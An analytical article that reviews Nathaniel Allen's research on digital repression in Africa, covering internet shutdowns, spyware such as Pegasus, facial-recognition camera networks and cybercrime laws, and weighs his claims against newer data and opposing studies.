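# Nathaniel Allen on digital repression and surveillance technology in Africa

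## Nathaniel Allen's work and the tools he describes

Nathaniel Allen, who also publishes as Nate D. F. Allen, is a scholar of African security. Between 2021 and 2024 he wrote, mostly with co-authors, about how African governments use digital technology against their critics by cutting off the internet, breaking into phones, watching public places through networked cameras, and prosecuting people for what they post. He usually calls this digital repression. Allen thinks these measures damage democracy and mostly fail to protect against crime and terrorism, which is how governments tend to justify them.

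### Career and writings

Allen is an associate professor at the Africa Center for Strategic Studies, where he oversees the teaching on cyber issues and peace operations. The centre is part of the US Defense Department's National Defense University in Washington. He has a doctorate in international relations and African studies from Johns Hopkins University, and he previously worked at the State Department, the House of Representatives and the US Institute of Peace. From 2015 he wrote often about Boko Haram, the jihadist insurgency in Nigeria, and in 2019 he published an article on the ethnic make-up of Sudan's security forces. His first listed publication on a cyber topic dates from January 2021. He has kept his earlier interest in security forces, and often asks how a surveillance tool affects civilian control over soldiers and spies.

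Allen sets out his views on repression in six texts. Brookings published *The promises and perils of Africa's digital revolution*, which he wrote alone, in March 2021, and *How digital espionage tools exacerbate authoritarianism across Africa*, which he wrote with the historian Matthew La Lime, that November. In January 2022 the Africa Center for Strategic Studies published *Deluge of Digital Repression Threatens African Security*, which he wrote with Catherine Lena Kelly, a specialist in the rule of law. The longest text, *The Downsides of Digital Revolution*, came out that December and covers state surveillance alongside organised cybercrime, sabotage and drone warfare. Allen wrote it with La Lime and Tomslin Samme-Nlar, an engineer who co-founded a digital policy foundation in Cameroon. In 2024 Allen and La Lime published an article in the Journal of Strategic Studies on how African governments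 gain influence in cyberspace with few capabilities of their own. That November the Africa Center for Strategic Studies published an article by Allen alone that maps the foreign companies supplying Africa's technology.

Both Brookings articles and the December 2022 report carry a note that the opinions are the authors' own. The January 2022 and November 2024 articles appeared on the Africa Center's website. Allen's employer is relevant whenever he discusses Chinese firms, because the United States competes with China for influence in Africa.

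Allen mostly compiles other people's findings. For the 2022 report, he and his colleagues reviewed scholarship, news articles and reports by research groups, and they warned that some of their conclusions were tentative because so little public data exists. The accuracy and age of his figures therefore depend on the counts he took them from.

His most recent work is on military AI. According to *Toolkit Offers Way to Navigate AI* (2026), an article in the US Africa Command's magazine Africa Defense Forum (ADF), Allen is now the centre's faculty lead for cyber threats and strategic technologies, and he led the writing of a 76-page guide to AI for African armed forces, a project that began in 2023. The Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence for Africa's Defense Forces* (2026) came out on 27 February and covers why and how a defence ministry might adopt AI. In his interview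 with ADF, Allen worried about AI-generated falsehoods and about insurgents fitting commercial drones with automatic targeting. None of this revises what he wrote about repression, so his views on that subject date from 2021 to 2024.

### What counts as digital repression

Allen and Kelly define digital repression as tactics that use or manipulate digital technology to restrict communication, invade privacy, limit free speech, stifle opposition and undermine democratic checks and balances. The definition depends on how a government uses a tool, and Allen accepts that the same equipment can have legitimate uses. In his first Brookings article, he credits cameras and facial recognition with helping the Kenyan authorities respond quickly when the Islamist group al-Shabaab attacked a Nairobi hotel in 2019.

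Ministers rarely say that they intend to silence people, so outsiders have to infer that intent from who is jailed or cut off from the internet. In virtually all of Allen and Kelly's examples, the law that enabled repression was part of a wider effort against fraud, hacking, espionage or hate speech.

Many other writers prefer the term digital authoritarianism. *A New Type of Threat*, an article on West Africa in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, defines it as the use of digital technology to "surveil, repress, and manipulate populations", and includes disinformation and cyberattacks among its methods. The term is more useful if it refers only to governments that rely on digital repression to stay in power. Under that definition, an elected government that commits an act of digital repression is not necessarily a digital autocracy. Allen finds several elected governments that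 have committed such acts.

### Internet shutdowns

In an internet shutdown, a government deliberately cuts or restricts access to the internet or to particular platforms. It can do this quickly because most people connect through a handful of companies. According to Allen's 2024 figures for the Africa Center for Strategic Studies, five operators serve about two-thirds of all telecom subscribers in Africa. These companies control the physical network and need the government's permission to do business. When ordered, they can disconnect a region or a whole country, or block a single service, as they did with Twitter in Nigeria in 2021. The government does not have to know who its opponents are, because everyone on the network loses access.

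Allen and Kelly counted at least 10 African countries with a major internet shutdown in 2021, more than in any other region of the world. The shutdowns in Uganda, the Republic of the Congo and Guinea came around contested elections, while those in Togo, Eswatini and Sudan targeted people protesting for democracy or civilian rule. Leaders also shut off the internet in three countries that Allen and Kelly class as freer. Niger's did so around a closely watched election, and those of Senegal and Burkina Faso did so when crowds took to the streets. Soldiers have since seized power in Niger and Burkina Faso, so Senegal is now the better example of a shutdown in a freer country. It cut connections again in February 2024 amid protests over an election, according to the Institute for Security Studies, an African research organisation.

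The standard count comes from Access Now, a digital rights group, and the #KeepItOn coalition, which has more than 366 member organisations. Rosson and Anthonio (2026), in *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance*, wrote up the latest edition. Africa's record used to be 19 shutdowns, in 2020 and 2021. The Internet Society's *Internet Shutdowns at Record High in Africa as Access 'Weaponised'* gives 21 for 2024, in 15 countries. For 2025, Access Now's *Resilience and resistance* (2026) has 30, again in 15 countries. (ADF's *Internet Shutdowns Spread in Africa* (2026) cites the same research but gives 36; Access Now's own number is the safer one.)

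Shutdowns in Africa rose by more than half between 2021 and 2025. Allen and Kelly's figure of 10 is not comparable with these totals because it is a number of countries and includes only major shutdowns. The recent growth came from repeated shutdowns in the same countries, as the average rose from 1.4 per affected country in 2024 to two in 2025. Tanzania had the most. ADF reports eight there in 2025, including one that lasted five days around the October election while government forces cracked down on protesters.

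Africa's share of the world's internet shutdowns also depends on whether one counts shutdowns or countries. Access Now's *KeepItOn Internet Shutdowns 2025* records 313 shutdowns in 52 countries that year, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. African governments were responsible for just under a tenth of the shutdowns, but African countries made up more than a quarter of the countries affected. Some of these cases fit Allen's definition badly, such as shutdowns to stop cheating in national exams, which are heavy-handed but hardly attacks on the opposition.

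### Spyware

Spyware is software that secretly gives an operator access to the data on a phone or computer. The best-known product is Pegasus, which the Israeli firm NSO Group sells to governments. Once a security agency has bought a licence and chosen a phone number, Pegasus can get into the phone without the owner tapping on anything. Allen and La Lime explain that the operator then has full access to the device's data. Encrypted messaging offers little protection, since the operator can read messages on the phone itself. According to Allen and Kelly, the agency may later use what it learns for blackmail, harassment or a well-timed arrest.

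Spyware is much harder to count than shutdowns, which are public and affect everyone, because it is used secretly against individuals. Allen and colleagues mapped three products, Pegasus, FinFisher and Hacking Team's software, using research by Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that traces spyware through its technical footprints. The map marks 12 African countries as operators of at least one product and four more where researchers found only infections. A foreign government may well be responsible for an infection, so a country's presence on the map doesn't necessarily mean that its own government used spyware. The numbers are also unreliable. The report's text gives at least 16 African countries with Pegasus infections, but the map marks Pegasus infections in only nine, and 16 is its total for all three products.

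Kenya and South Africa are among the operators on the map, along with harsher governments such as those of Egypt and Rwanda. Allen and La Lime single out Zambia and Mozambique as democratic-leaning states that may run Pegasus. They concede that little is known about how either government uses it, and that both might be using it for ordinary police work. They suspect Zambia more because its officials had already used other foreign technology to intercept opponents' encrypted communications. That is a reasonable inference from the government's past behavior, but it is not evidence about Pegasus. The leaked phone numbers that prompted their 2021 article provided more information about Morocco and Rwanda, whose targets included foreign leaders.

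### Social media monitoring

Governments also monitor what people post publicly. Allen and Kelly mention automated tools for expansive surveillance of social media, but give no detail about the products. Such software generally collects public posts, searches them for names, phrases or places, and shows an official which accounts are spreading a message. The official then needs a real name for the account, which SIM registration rules can help provide. Allen and colleagues describe Nigeria's attempt to tie every SIM card to a national identity number backed by biometric data such as fingerprints. Benin, Liberia, Mozambique, Tanzania, Uganda and Zambia had adopted similar laws or were about to. Nigeria's stated aim was to stop terrorists from using phones anonymously, but registration also takes anonymity away from protest organisers.

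Citizens can use this tool against governments more easily than any other Allen discusses. Bellingcat, a non-profit group of investigators, has combined public posts with satellite images to document a possible massacre by pro-government forces in Ethiopia's Tigray region.

### Cameras and facial recognition

Allen writes more about spyware and shutdowns than about cameras, which get a paragraph or less in most of his texts. Police usually get the cameras through a safe city project, a package of networked cameras, command centres and software that companies sell as a way to reduce crime. The cameras send video to the command centre, where facial recognition software measures the features of a face and compares them with stored images, for example from a police file or an identity register. If the software finds a match, police learn who the person is and where and when they were filmed.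 Other software does the same for car number plates. Police can also search old footage, so they may identify and visit a protester a week after a demonstration. According to Allen and colleagues, Uganda reportedly used its camera network to identify and arrest more than 800 activists during protests in 2020. They thought the cameras in Nairobi, whose stated purpose was to fight ordinary crime, had brought little benefit.

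In his first Brookings article, Allen wrote that 15 African countries used AI-enabled surveillance, meaning cameras with facial recognition and software that analyses the footage. The number came from a 2019 publication by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. Allen last used it in the December 2022 report, which still gave 15 as the current total although the figure was already dated.

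No newer count covers the whole continent in the same way. The best recent evidence is a March 2026 study from the Institute of Development Studies in Britain, edited by Wairagala Wakabi and Tony Roberts, which uses the label "smart city" for much the same packages. *Chinese Artificial Intelligence Surveillance in 11 African Countries* (Shinn, 2026) lists the countries the study covers: Algeria, Egypt, Kenya, Mauritius, Mozambique, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe. The editors chose these 11, so the number does not indicate a fall from 15.

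The study also found that the 11 governments have spent at least $2 billion on such systems, according to IPS's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa to Spy* (2026). Semafor's *Africa's rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026) reports that Nigeria alone accounts for more than $470 million of this, spent on recognising faces and number plates. Given these sums, cameras deserve more room than Allen gave them. The list of countries also supports his point about freer countries, since it includes Mauritius, which Allen and Kelly praised in 2022 as a leader in both democratic governance and information technology policy.

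### Cybercrime laws

The last tool on Allen's list is cybercrime law, which needs no special equipment. Almost every state needs laws against hacking and online fraud, but a government can add offences to them so vague that they cover ordinary criticism. Allen and Kelly take Tanzania as their main case. Its Cybercrimes Act of 2015, officially a response to rising digital crime, bans "insulting" speech, lets law enforcement act on violations without judicial checks, and allows the authorities to pursue whistleblowers who use government data to expose wrongdoing. In 2018, the Electronic and Postal Communications Regulations also required bloggers to register with the government and internet cafes to keep surveillance video of their customers.

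Each rule makes the others more useful. If a blogger in Dar es Salaam accuses an official of theft, the government already has the blogger's name from registration. If the post came from an anonymous account in a cafe, the video may show who was at the computer. The police can then treat the post as an insult and act without a judge's approval. Allen and Kelly argue that the broad offences and disproportionate penalties led to the unjustified detention and arrest of opposition figures, journalists and activists, and discouraged political debate more widely. These laws, social media outages and a suspension of text messaging were the government's main tools of digital repression before the October 2020 election, which Allen and Kelly call fraudulent.

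Benin's Digital Code of 2018 makes it a crime to publish false information online. The authorities used it to arrest journalists who had reported on officials' embarrassing public statements. Côte d'Ivoire used its existing defamation rules, rather than a new law, to hold journalists criminally liable for online stories about prison conditions and possible corruption.

Mali's cybercrime law of May 2019 is mainly about surveillance. It gave defence and security bodies wide powers to copy private data and intercept citizens' communications in real time. Mali had an elected government at the time, and Allen and colleagues use the law to show that democracies also weaken their own safeguards. They quote Kamissa Camara, who was minister for the digital economy in the government that a coup removed in 2020. Because the law does not clearly define threats, she said, "anyone who speaks against the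 government can be tried."

Arrests have not eased since Allen wrote. Paradigm Initiative, an African digital rights organisation, reviewed 29 countries for its LONDA 2025 report. According to Global Voices' *The signal we cannot ignore* (2026), some passed better laws to protect users' data, but many governments stepped up arrests, surveillance and shutdowns.

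## Does digital repression make states safer or rulers stronger?

African governments usually defend digital repression as protection against terrorism, organised crime and incitement to violence. These threats are real. In September 2013 al-Shabaab killed 67 people at Nairobi's Westgate shopping complex. Coda Story, a news site that examined the city's police cameras nine years after they were installed, describes politicians under extreme pressure to find a solution. Allen accepts part of this argument, and in his first Brookings article he credited Nairobi's cameras with helping the response to the 2019 hotel attack.

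Allen and Kelly argue in their 2022 article for the Africa Center for Strategic Studies that digital repression fails even as a security policy. They call it "ineffective, if not downright harmful" because it is expensive, brings no lasting protection and may feed the unrest that governments say they want to prevent. They apply this judgment to both public safety and the survival of rulers, but the evidence supports the claim about safety much better. A shutdown that puts citizens in more danger may still help a president through an election.

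### Nairobi's cameras

In 2014 the Chinese firm Huawei and Safaricom, Kenya's leading telecom company, began connecting cameras in central Nairobi to a control centre at police headquarters. There are now more than 1,800 cameras. Francois (2020) wrote in *Huawei's surveillance tech in Kenya* that police had previously lacked coordination and could take hours to answer a call. During the hotel attack, the centre tracked officers' positions, sent them to the scene and traced the attackers' vehicle. The siege ended in less than 24 hours. Francois relied on a Huawei manager and a policeman who was still in training during the attack and watched it on television. The system probably helped, but neither man was well placed to judge how much.

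Huawei also claimed that crime fell by 46% between 2014 and 2015 in the areas its system covered. It has since removed the claim from its website, according to Coda Story. *Watching Huawei's "Safe Cities"*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the claim with police figures, which show a smaller fall in Nairobi and a slight rise in Mombasa, where Huawei also installed equipment in 2014. The fall in Nairobi had reversed by 2017, when the city had 7,434 reported crimes, about 10% more than the 6,732 in 2014, according to Francois.

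Allen cited this fall and rise as a reason to doubt the cameras. But a before-and-after comparison can't show what would have happened without them. That requires a similar city with no cameras, and neither Huawei nor its critics offer one. The nearest substitute is the national total. According to Nairobi News' *Nairobi streets safer as crime rate drops*, crime rose 4% across Kenya in 2015 while it fell in the capital. This is evidence for the cameras, although Mombasa had them too and did worse. The counts also aren't adjusted for population growth, and people may report more crimes once the police start answering faster.

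Later figures don't show a steady rise in crime either. Phionah Uhuru, writing for the Edgelands Institute, which studies digital security in cities, says Nairobi had 6,686 reported crimes in 2021, up 14.4% from the year before, though her source may mean 2022. That total was still slightly below the 2014 level.

Nobody has shown that the cameras reduce crime, though this doesn't prove that they have no effect. Edgelands found little evidence of a link in 2023. *AI and the New Machinery of African Repression*, published by African Arguments, reports that the March 2026 study of 11 African countries also found little independent evidence, and puts Kenya's spending on such systems at $219 million. At that price, the governments and companies should have to prove that the cameras work. Huawei's manager told Francois that the system can't address causes of crime such as unemployment, which is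 close to Allen's view.

### What shutdowns cost

Allen and Kelly's main evidence on cost comes from Sudan. They report that its 2019 shutdown cost $1.9 billion over 1,560 hours, or about $1.2 million an hour. The total cost and duration match those in *Government Internet Shutdowns Cost $8 Billion in 2019* by Top10VPN, a website that reviews tools for getting around internet blocks. The 1,560 hours must cover more than one shutdown, because Sudan's long blackout that summer lasted 37 days, from 3 June to 9 July, which is fewer than 900 hours.

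Nobody measures these losses directly. The Top10VPN figures come from *The Cost of Internet Shutdowns 2019* (Woodhams and Migliano, 2020), which sets a fixed daily cost for each country and type of restriction and multiplies it by the length of the shutdown. For Algeria, a full blackout costs about $102 million a day, so a three-hour blackout costs an eighth of that, or $12.7 million. Blocking only YouTube costs $2.7 million a day. This method counts an hour at midnight the same as an hour at noon, and it does not account for purchases that people merely postpone until the connection returns.

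The best-known calculator is the *Cost of Shutdown Tool* from NetBlocks, a group that monitors internet access. It gives what NetBlocks calls "rough estimates", based on two published methods, one of them from Brookings. Advocacy Assembly's training guide, *Unveiling the Economic Costs of Internet Shutdowns*, warns that the Brookings method counts only lost GDP, leaving out damage such as lost tax revenue and businesses that never expand. The estimates could therefore be too low as well as too high. The Internet Society's *NetLoss Calculator* (2025) uses econometrics, the statistical analysis of past data, to try to get a more precise answer.

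Estimates of what Sudan's 37-day blackout cost vary widely. Global Voices' *Internet shutdowns in Sudan* (2020) collected several, including almost $1.7 billion from NetBlocks and more than $750 million from Al Jazeera. A World Bank figure of $45 million a day also comes to about $1.7 billion, so it and the NetBlocks estimate may not be independent. The telecom company Zain put its own direct losses at $4.4 million, about a quarter of its monthly revenue. The blackout clearly did serious economic damage, but the estimates are too uncertain to support a precise hourly figure.

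Allen and Kelly's Nigerian example is weaker. They say the government's ban on Twitter cost an estimated $367 million in two months of 2021, or about $6 million a day. Nigerians could still use the rest of the internet, so the true loss depends on how many businesses moved to another platform or found a way around the ban.

Even an exact cost would not settle whether shutdowns work, since a government could reasonably accept a high cost to stop a massacre. Evidence that shutdowns or the other restrictions prevent violence is lacking. Allen and Kelly found little or no evidence that punishing speech restrains violent groups. They found better evidence for two milder measures: social media companies removing extremists, and independent news organisations checking facts. Allen and colleagues also reported limited success for Nigeria's rule tying SIM cards to biometric identity. A kidnapper can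 evade such a rule by using a stolen phone, while an ordinary protester will probably carry her own.

### Conflict and fallen rulers

Allen and Kelly also suggest that digital repression fuels instability. Three-quarters of the 16 African countries then facing armed conflict were authoritarian or semi-authoritarian, and they take this as a sign that political exclusion is central to these conflicts. But war also gives governments reasons to censor and arrest people, so the figure doesn't show which came first. It also doesn't establish a link between authoritarian rule and conflict without a comparison with countries at peace, because three-quarters of those might be authoritarian or semi-authoritarian too. And the figure covers authoritarian rule in general, not digital repression specifically.

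They then list rulers who fell despite heavy use of these tools: Robert Mugabe in Zimbabwe, Omar al-Bashir in Sudan and Abdelaziz Bouteflika in Algeria. They add Ethiopia's ruling coalition, the EPRDF, which lost power in 2018 although it had one of Africa's most sophisticated surveillance systems. These cases prove that digital repression doesn't guarantee staying in power, but they can't show whether it improves the odds, because the list leaves out rulers who used similar tools and stayed, such as Museveni in Uganda and Paul Kagame in Rwanda. Mugabe is also a doubtful example, since his party kept power after the army forced him out in 2017.

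### Do digital tools keep autocrats in power?

Three American researchers, Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright, take nearly the opposite view in *The Digital Dictators* (Foreign Affairs, 2020). They argue that technology gives autocrats cheaper and less intrusive ways to keep control. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had almost 100,000 regular employees in 1989, whereas software can read messages and track people's movements without the government paying people to do it. Once citizens assume that the government is watching, they change their behaviour and the government has less need for force.

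Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020), in *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, tested the argument on dictatorships around the world between 2001 and 2017. They combined six expert ratings of practices such as censoring social media and shutting down the internet into one index of digital repression, and followed each regime over time. When a regime's score rose by one unit, slightly more than a standard deviation, the chance of an anti-government protest the following year fell by four to six percentage points. The average chance was 58%. This is a problem for Allen and Kelly because protests have become a leading cause of regime collapse, bringing down 23% of the dictatorships that fell in this period.

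Frantz and colleagues' results on regime survival are much weaker. Regimes with more digital repression were less likely to collapse, by about 1.3 percentage points a year for each unit of repression, against an average risk of 3.7%. But this result was not statistically significant under two other standard methods, and when they looked at changes within the same regime, they found an effect close to zero. Their sample contained only 41 collapses, so they could easily have missed a modest effect.

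They also point out that the typical dictatorship lasted about ten years between 1946 and 2000, but has lasted almost 25 years since then. That comparison adds little, because many of the later regimes, including Cuba's, which dates from 1959, were decades old before they had any of these tools. On this evidence, digital repression probably reduces protest, but whether it prolongs a regime remains uncertain.

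### The elections in Uganda and Tanzania

Allen's account of Uganda's 2021 election is closer to the view of Kendall-Taylor and her colleagues than to his later article with Kelly. He wrote that the authorities hacked opposition leader Bobi Wine's encrypted communications, ran an online influence operation and shut down the internet, and that these efforts helped Museveni win a sixth term. Allen and Kelly allow for this when they say that restrictions may serve a leader's short-term interests at the expense of long-term stability. But a leader who keeps winning in the short term can stay in power for a long time, as Museveni has since 1986.

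Museveni won a seventh term in January 2026, and the Ugandan tabloid Red Pepper celebrated the result in *AU, World leaders hail M7 as he storms to 7th term* (2026). Days before the vote, the government had begun a week-long internet shutdown, officially for national security. Wine's party still kept up its online presence by coordinating reposts and mobilising Ugandans abroad, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *Uganda's Digital Duel Reveals the Latest Election Manipulation Tactics* (2026). Both main parties used fake accounts, and the ruling party's network also spread AI-generated videos. So online deception was a problem in this election, but the government's side was responsible for much of it.

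It's hard to say how much any of this helped Museveni. Just under half of Ugandans own a smartphone, and his government also barred the country's main independent media group from covering rallies. Allen's claim about 2021 has the same problem, since he can't separate the effect of the digital tools from that of everything else an incumbent controls. The election did not make Ugandans safer. The UN's human rights office has received more reports of disappearances, torture and arbitrary arrests since the vote, according to Global Issues' *Fear grows as freedoms shrink in Uganda* (2026), and Wine has gone into exile after death threats.

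Tanzania's election of 29 October 2025 was far bloodier. The authorities had already charged the main opposition leader, Tundu Lissu, with treason and barred his party from running. On election day the internet went down across the country, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *Offline and silenced*. Mass protests broke out anyway. Officials declared President Samia Suluhu Hassan the winner with 98% of the vote, according to allAfrica's *No Accountability One Year After Tanzania Election Violence* (2026). A government-appointed inquiry found that at least 518 people died, many from gunshot wounds. A Human Rights Watch researcher quoted in a Deutsche Welle investigation thinks the real number is far higher (allAfrica, *Tanzania*, 2026).

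Hassan describes the unrest as an attempt to overthrow the government. If the shutdown's purpose was to keep people safe, it failed badly. It was more useful for hiding what the security forces did. The blackout delayed the release of some footage, and Deutsche Welle could not determine the location or publication date of every video. According to an Amnesty International statement republished by allAfrica, a year after the election the authorities had not criminally investigated any official and were using counterterrorism laws against critics.

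This fits another result from Frantz and colleagues, who found that dictatorships tended to increase torture and political killings along with digital repression, rather than substitute digital repression for violence. Hassan is still president, although nobody can know whether she would have lost power if the internet had stayed on.

### Spyware and coups

Rulers may also have reason to fear the tools they buy. The security service that operates a spyware system chooses which phones to hack, and it could choose the president's. Allen and La Lime took this risk seriously in their 2021 article for Brookings because Morocco's intelligence services appeared to have selected their own king as a person of interest. An officer planning a coup could use a ruler's phone to find out where he will be, whom he trusts and whether he suspects anything. Allen and La Lime thought spyware might weaken civilian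 control wherever security services face little oversight. They noted that Africa had seen six coup attempts and four successful coups that year, the most since the 1990s.

The danger is plausible, but Allen and La Lime don't identify any coup in which the plotters used spyware. A ruler can also use the same software against disloyal officers. Frantz and colleagues list monitoring insiders as one benefit of digital repression for dictators. They found that coups ousted about a third of the dictatorships that fell between 1946 and 2000, but only about 9% of those that fell between 2001 and 2017. That decline doesn't prove that surveillance protects rulers, and it predates the coups that worried Allen and La Lime.

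Whether spyware protects or endangers a president probably depends on whether its operators are loyal to him. By 2021, Kagame and Côte d'Ivoire's Alassane Ouattara had gone to great lengths to secure their phones, and Cameroon's Paul Biya reportedly avoided mobile communications altogether, though the threat of foreign spying was reason enough for these precautions.

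## Chinese and Western suppliers compared

African governments import most of their surveillance technology, and much of the debate about it concerns China. Some writers think China is exporting its own way of controlling people. Others reply that Western and Israeli firms sell equally intrusive tools and are blamed less. Allen takes a middle position. He considers Chinese firms closer to their government, but he also criticises the European and Israeli companies whose products African governments have used against dissidents.

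### Is China exporting its model?

Alina Polyakova and Chris Meserole, two American researchers, argued in 2019 that China was exporting digital authoritarianism. Carter and Carter (2025), in *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, list them among the many think tanks, news outlets and politicians who believe that Chinese technology harms politics in the countries that buy it. Claire Metelits and Gabriel Delsol apply the argument to West Africa in *A New Type of Threat*. They say China spreads its values to like-minded governments through influence campaigns and sales of facial recognition and policing systems. They concede that Chinese firms also want profits and that Israeli, French, British and American firms sell to the same leaders, but they think the non-Chinese firms act only for money.

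The best-known reply is *Don't blame China for the rise of digital authoritarianism in Africa* (2021), published first by the London School of Economics and then by the Foreign Policy Research Institute. It argues that blaming China alone excuses the African leaders who choose to buy these tools, and points out that France, the United States, Britain, Israel and Germany supply spyware and censorship software to fragile democracies and illiberal governments. The charge of hypocrisy is fair, but it doesn't show that Chinese exports are harmless. The article more usefully proposes checking, country by country, whether a government has used Chinese tools to copy Beijing's methods.

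Bulelani Jili, who studies Chinese surveillance technology in Kenya, doubts that China has a single model to export. In *Digital Sovereignty in Postcolonial Africa*, he counts 16 African governments that use Huawei's surveillance technology. He says a country's type of government poorly predicts whether it buys such tools, and that research on Chinese investment in Africa finds that domestic politics shape the deals.

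In a 2021 article for Brookings, Allen and La Lime wrote that African clients had tracked or cracked down on dissidents with tools from five major sellers: Huawei, Britain's Gamma Group, Milan's Hacking Team, France's Amesys and Israel's NSO Group. A year later Allen and colleagues distinguished Chinese firms linked to the state, such as Huawei, ZTE and Cloudwalk, from private companies with "less overt affiliations" to Western governments, such as NSO Group and Hacking Team. Those governments could still be involved, as Israel's was in Uganda's surveillance.

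### Huawei in Uganda

Uganda tried European spyware before it turned to Huawei for help. Parkinson, Bariyo and Chin (2019), who investigated Huawei's work in Africa for the Wall Street Journal, report that around the 2016 election the government installed FinFisher on the Wi-Fi networks of several Kampala hotels. The software reached only devices that joined those networks, and it couldn't read encrypted services such as WhatsApp. In early 2017 the security services received another product, modelled on Pegasus, and five Israeli government technicians trained officers to use it. The newspaper first implied that this product was Pegasus, then issued a correction.

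That year Museveni faced protests over his plan to abolish the presidential age limit. According to Ugandan security officials, he told his police chief to ask the Chinese government for help with digital surveillance. Dozens of police officers went to Beijing for training and then to Huawei's headquarters in Shenzhen. A Chinese embassy official travelled with them and sat in on the meetings. Huawei executives suggested that the Ugandans study a surveillance system in Algeria. One official said that in Algeria they discussed hacking opposition members. Huawei denies having sold safe city systems there.

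In July and August 2018 the singer and member of parliament Bobi Wine drew tens of thousands of people to concerts at which he called on Museveni to step down. After he was arrested and severely beaten, he went to the United States for medical treatment. By early December he was back in Uganda, and a police cyber unit was listening to his phone calls but could not understand his coded slang. The officers spent days trying to break into his WhatsApp and Skype communications with spyware, then asked the Huawei technicians working in their offices for help. The technicians got in within two days. In a WhatsApp group, the police found the names of 11 politicians whom Wine planned to bring on stage at his next concert. Hundreds of officers went to the venue and arrested dozens of people.

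Parkinson and colleagues relied mainly on unnamed security officials, but also saw police documents that named the Huawei engineers and screenshots of Wine's messages. Huawei told them that it had never engaged in hacking and had "neither the contracts, nor the capabilities, to do so." A Ugandan government spokesman confirmed that Huawei technicians worked with the police and intelligence agencies, but denied that the government was targeting Wine. After the story came out, a presidential spokesman called it "totally false" and the Chinese embassy called it fake news, according to SecurityWeek's *Uganda, Zambia Deny Huawei Helped Spy on Political Opponents*. The documents and screenshots are stronger evidence than these general denials.

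In their 2022 article for the Africa Center for Strategic Studies, Allen and Kelly write that Ugandan authorities and Huawei officials hacked Wine's accounts during a rally in 2018, and that the hack led to his detention and torture and to his driver's death. But in the Wall Street Journal's account, the beating came in the summer and the hack in December, so the hack can't have caused the beating. The newspaper doesn't mention the driver's death. Its evidence supports a narrower charge, that Huawei employees helped the police break up a political event.

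Parkinson and colleagues found no evidence that Beijing was spying in Africa or that Huawei's executives in China knew about these operations. They also found nothing particular to Huawei's network that made the hacking possible. The technicians provided the skill, and the spyware apparently came from another company.

In Zambia, officials said that Huawei staff helped find the bloggers behind Koswe, a news site critical of President Edgar Lungu, by getting into their Facebook pages, finding their phone numbers and locating the phones with another company's spyware. Zambia's government called this account malicious. But in April 2019 the ruling party had boasted on Facebook that the police had tracked and arrested the bloggers with the help of "Chinese experts at Huawei".

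Uganda's camera network was a separate project, for which Museveni signed a $126 million contract with Huawei in May 2018. The police promised that the cameras would reduce violent crime, but opposition leaders feared that the police would use the footage against demonstrators, according to the South China Morning Post's *Uganda spends US$126 million on surveillance system with facial recognition from Huawei*. In November 2020, the arrest of two presidential candidates set off protests in which more than 50 people died.

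Allen and colleagues probably overstated the cameras' role when they linked them to more than 800 arrests. According to *Uganda is using Huawei's facial recognition tech to crack down on dissent* (2020), a Quartz Africa story kept by the AI Incident Database, the police confirmed that the cameras had helped them find "some of" the more than 836 suspects arrested. Other outlets dropped that qualification when they repeated the story. Biometric Update's *Ugandan police accused of using facial recognition system to fuel rights abuses*, for example, says the police used images from the system to track down all of them. The police used the cameras after the protests, but the number of people they identified that way is unknown.

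### European and Israeli spyware

The spyware map in the 2022 report by Allen and colleagues marks eight African governments as operators of a European product and five as operators of Pegasus, with Morocco in both groups. Seven of the eight, including Kenya, South Africa and Ethiopia, ran FinFisher. The map omits at least one likely case of FinFisher use, in Uganda. It also covers no Chinese products, so it can't show whether European firms sold more spyware than Chinese ones.

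Forensic traces on a phone can show that someone infected it with Pegasus or tried to, but a number's presence on the leaked list of 50,000 is much weaker evidence. According to The Observer, a Ugandan newspaper, the list does not identify who added the numbers or why, and nobody knows how many of the phones came under surveillance. Still, the list is clearly connected to spying. Investigators analysed 37 phones whose numbers were on it, and on many of them the time of a surveillance attempt closely matched the time recorded on the list, sometimes to within seconds.

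Citizen Lab scans networks for servers that behave like those controlling Pegasus spyware, then infers from the location of their apparent targets which government probably runs them. This method doesn't show whose phones the operator attacked or whether it had a legitimate reason.

Rwanda is the best-documented African case. Amnesty International's *Rwandan authorities chose thousands of activists, journalists and politicians to target* (2021) says the authorities used NSO's software to "potentially target" more than 3,500 people. It reports an actual infection on the phone of Carine Kanimba, whose father, Paul Rusesabagina, inspired the film *Hotel Rwanda*. Allen and La Lime left out "potentially" in their Brookings article, writing that Rwanda had used the software to target as many as 3,500 people. The people they name include Kayumba Nyamwasa, a former intelligence chief living in exile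 in South Africa, who has survived repeated attempts on his life.

Rwanda's government says it lacks the technical capability to use such software, according to The Times of Israel's *'Hotel Rwanda' activist's daughter said targeted by Israeli spyware*. The infection of Kanimba's phone doesn't disprove this on its own, because forensic traces may not identify the customer. But Rueckert and Pfenniger report in *Pegasus in Rwanda* that, according to several sources, Rwanda lost its access to Pegasus in 2021, which would mean it had access before then. They also found former ministers of Kagame's among the potential targets.

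Morocco reportedly selected about 10,000 numbers, more than any other NSO client except Mexico. It has also denied using Pegasus. In 2021, Allen and La Lime wrote that Morocco had listed French President Emmanuel Macron as a possible target and that Rwanda appeared to have selected South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa. In a 2022 report, Allen and colleagues went further, stating that Morocco and Rwanda used Pegasus to spy on the two presidents and that Morocco reportedly installed it on Macron's phone. The report describes no forensic finding from either president's phone. Its wording on the totals is more careful than in the 2021 account, stating only that Morocco contributed 10,000 numbers to the list and Rwanda 3,500.

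The evidence is thinner for Togo, Zambia and Mozambique. The 2022 map labels Zambia and Mozambique as operators, without the doubts that Allen and La Lime expressed in their 2021 Brookings article. That article reported infections in every suspected operator country except Mozambique, but the 2022 map shows infections in Mozambique and none in Rwanda or Togo, with no explanation for the change. The 2022 text also calls Togo one of the top users of Pegasus.

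### Does the supplier's origin matter?

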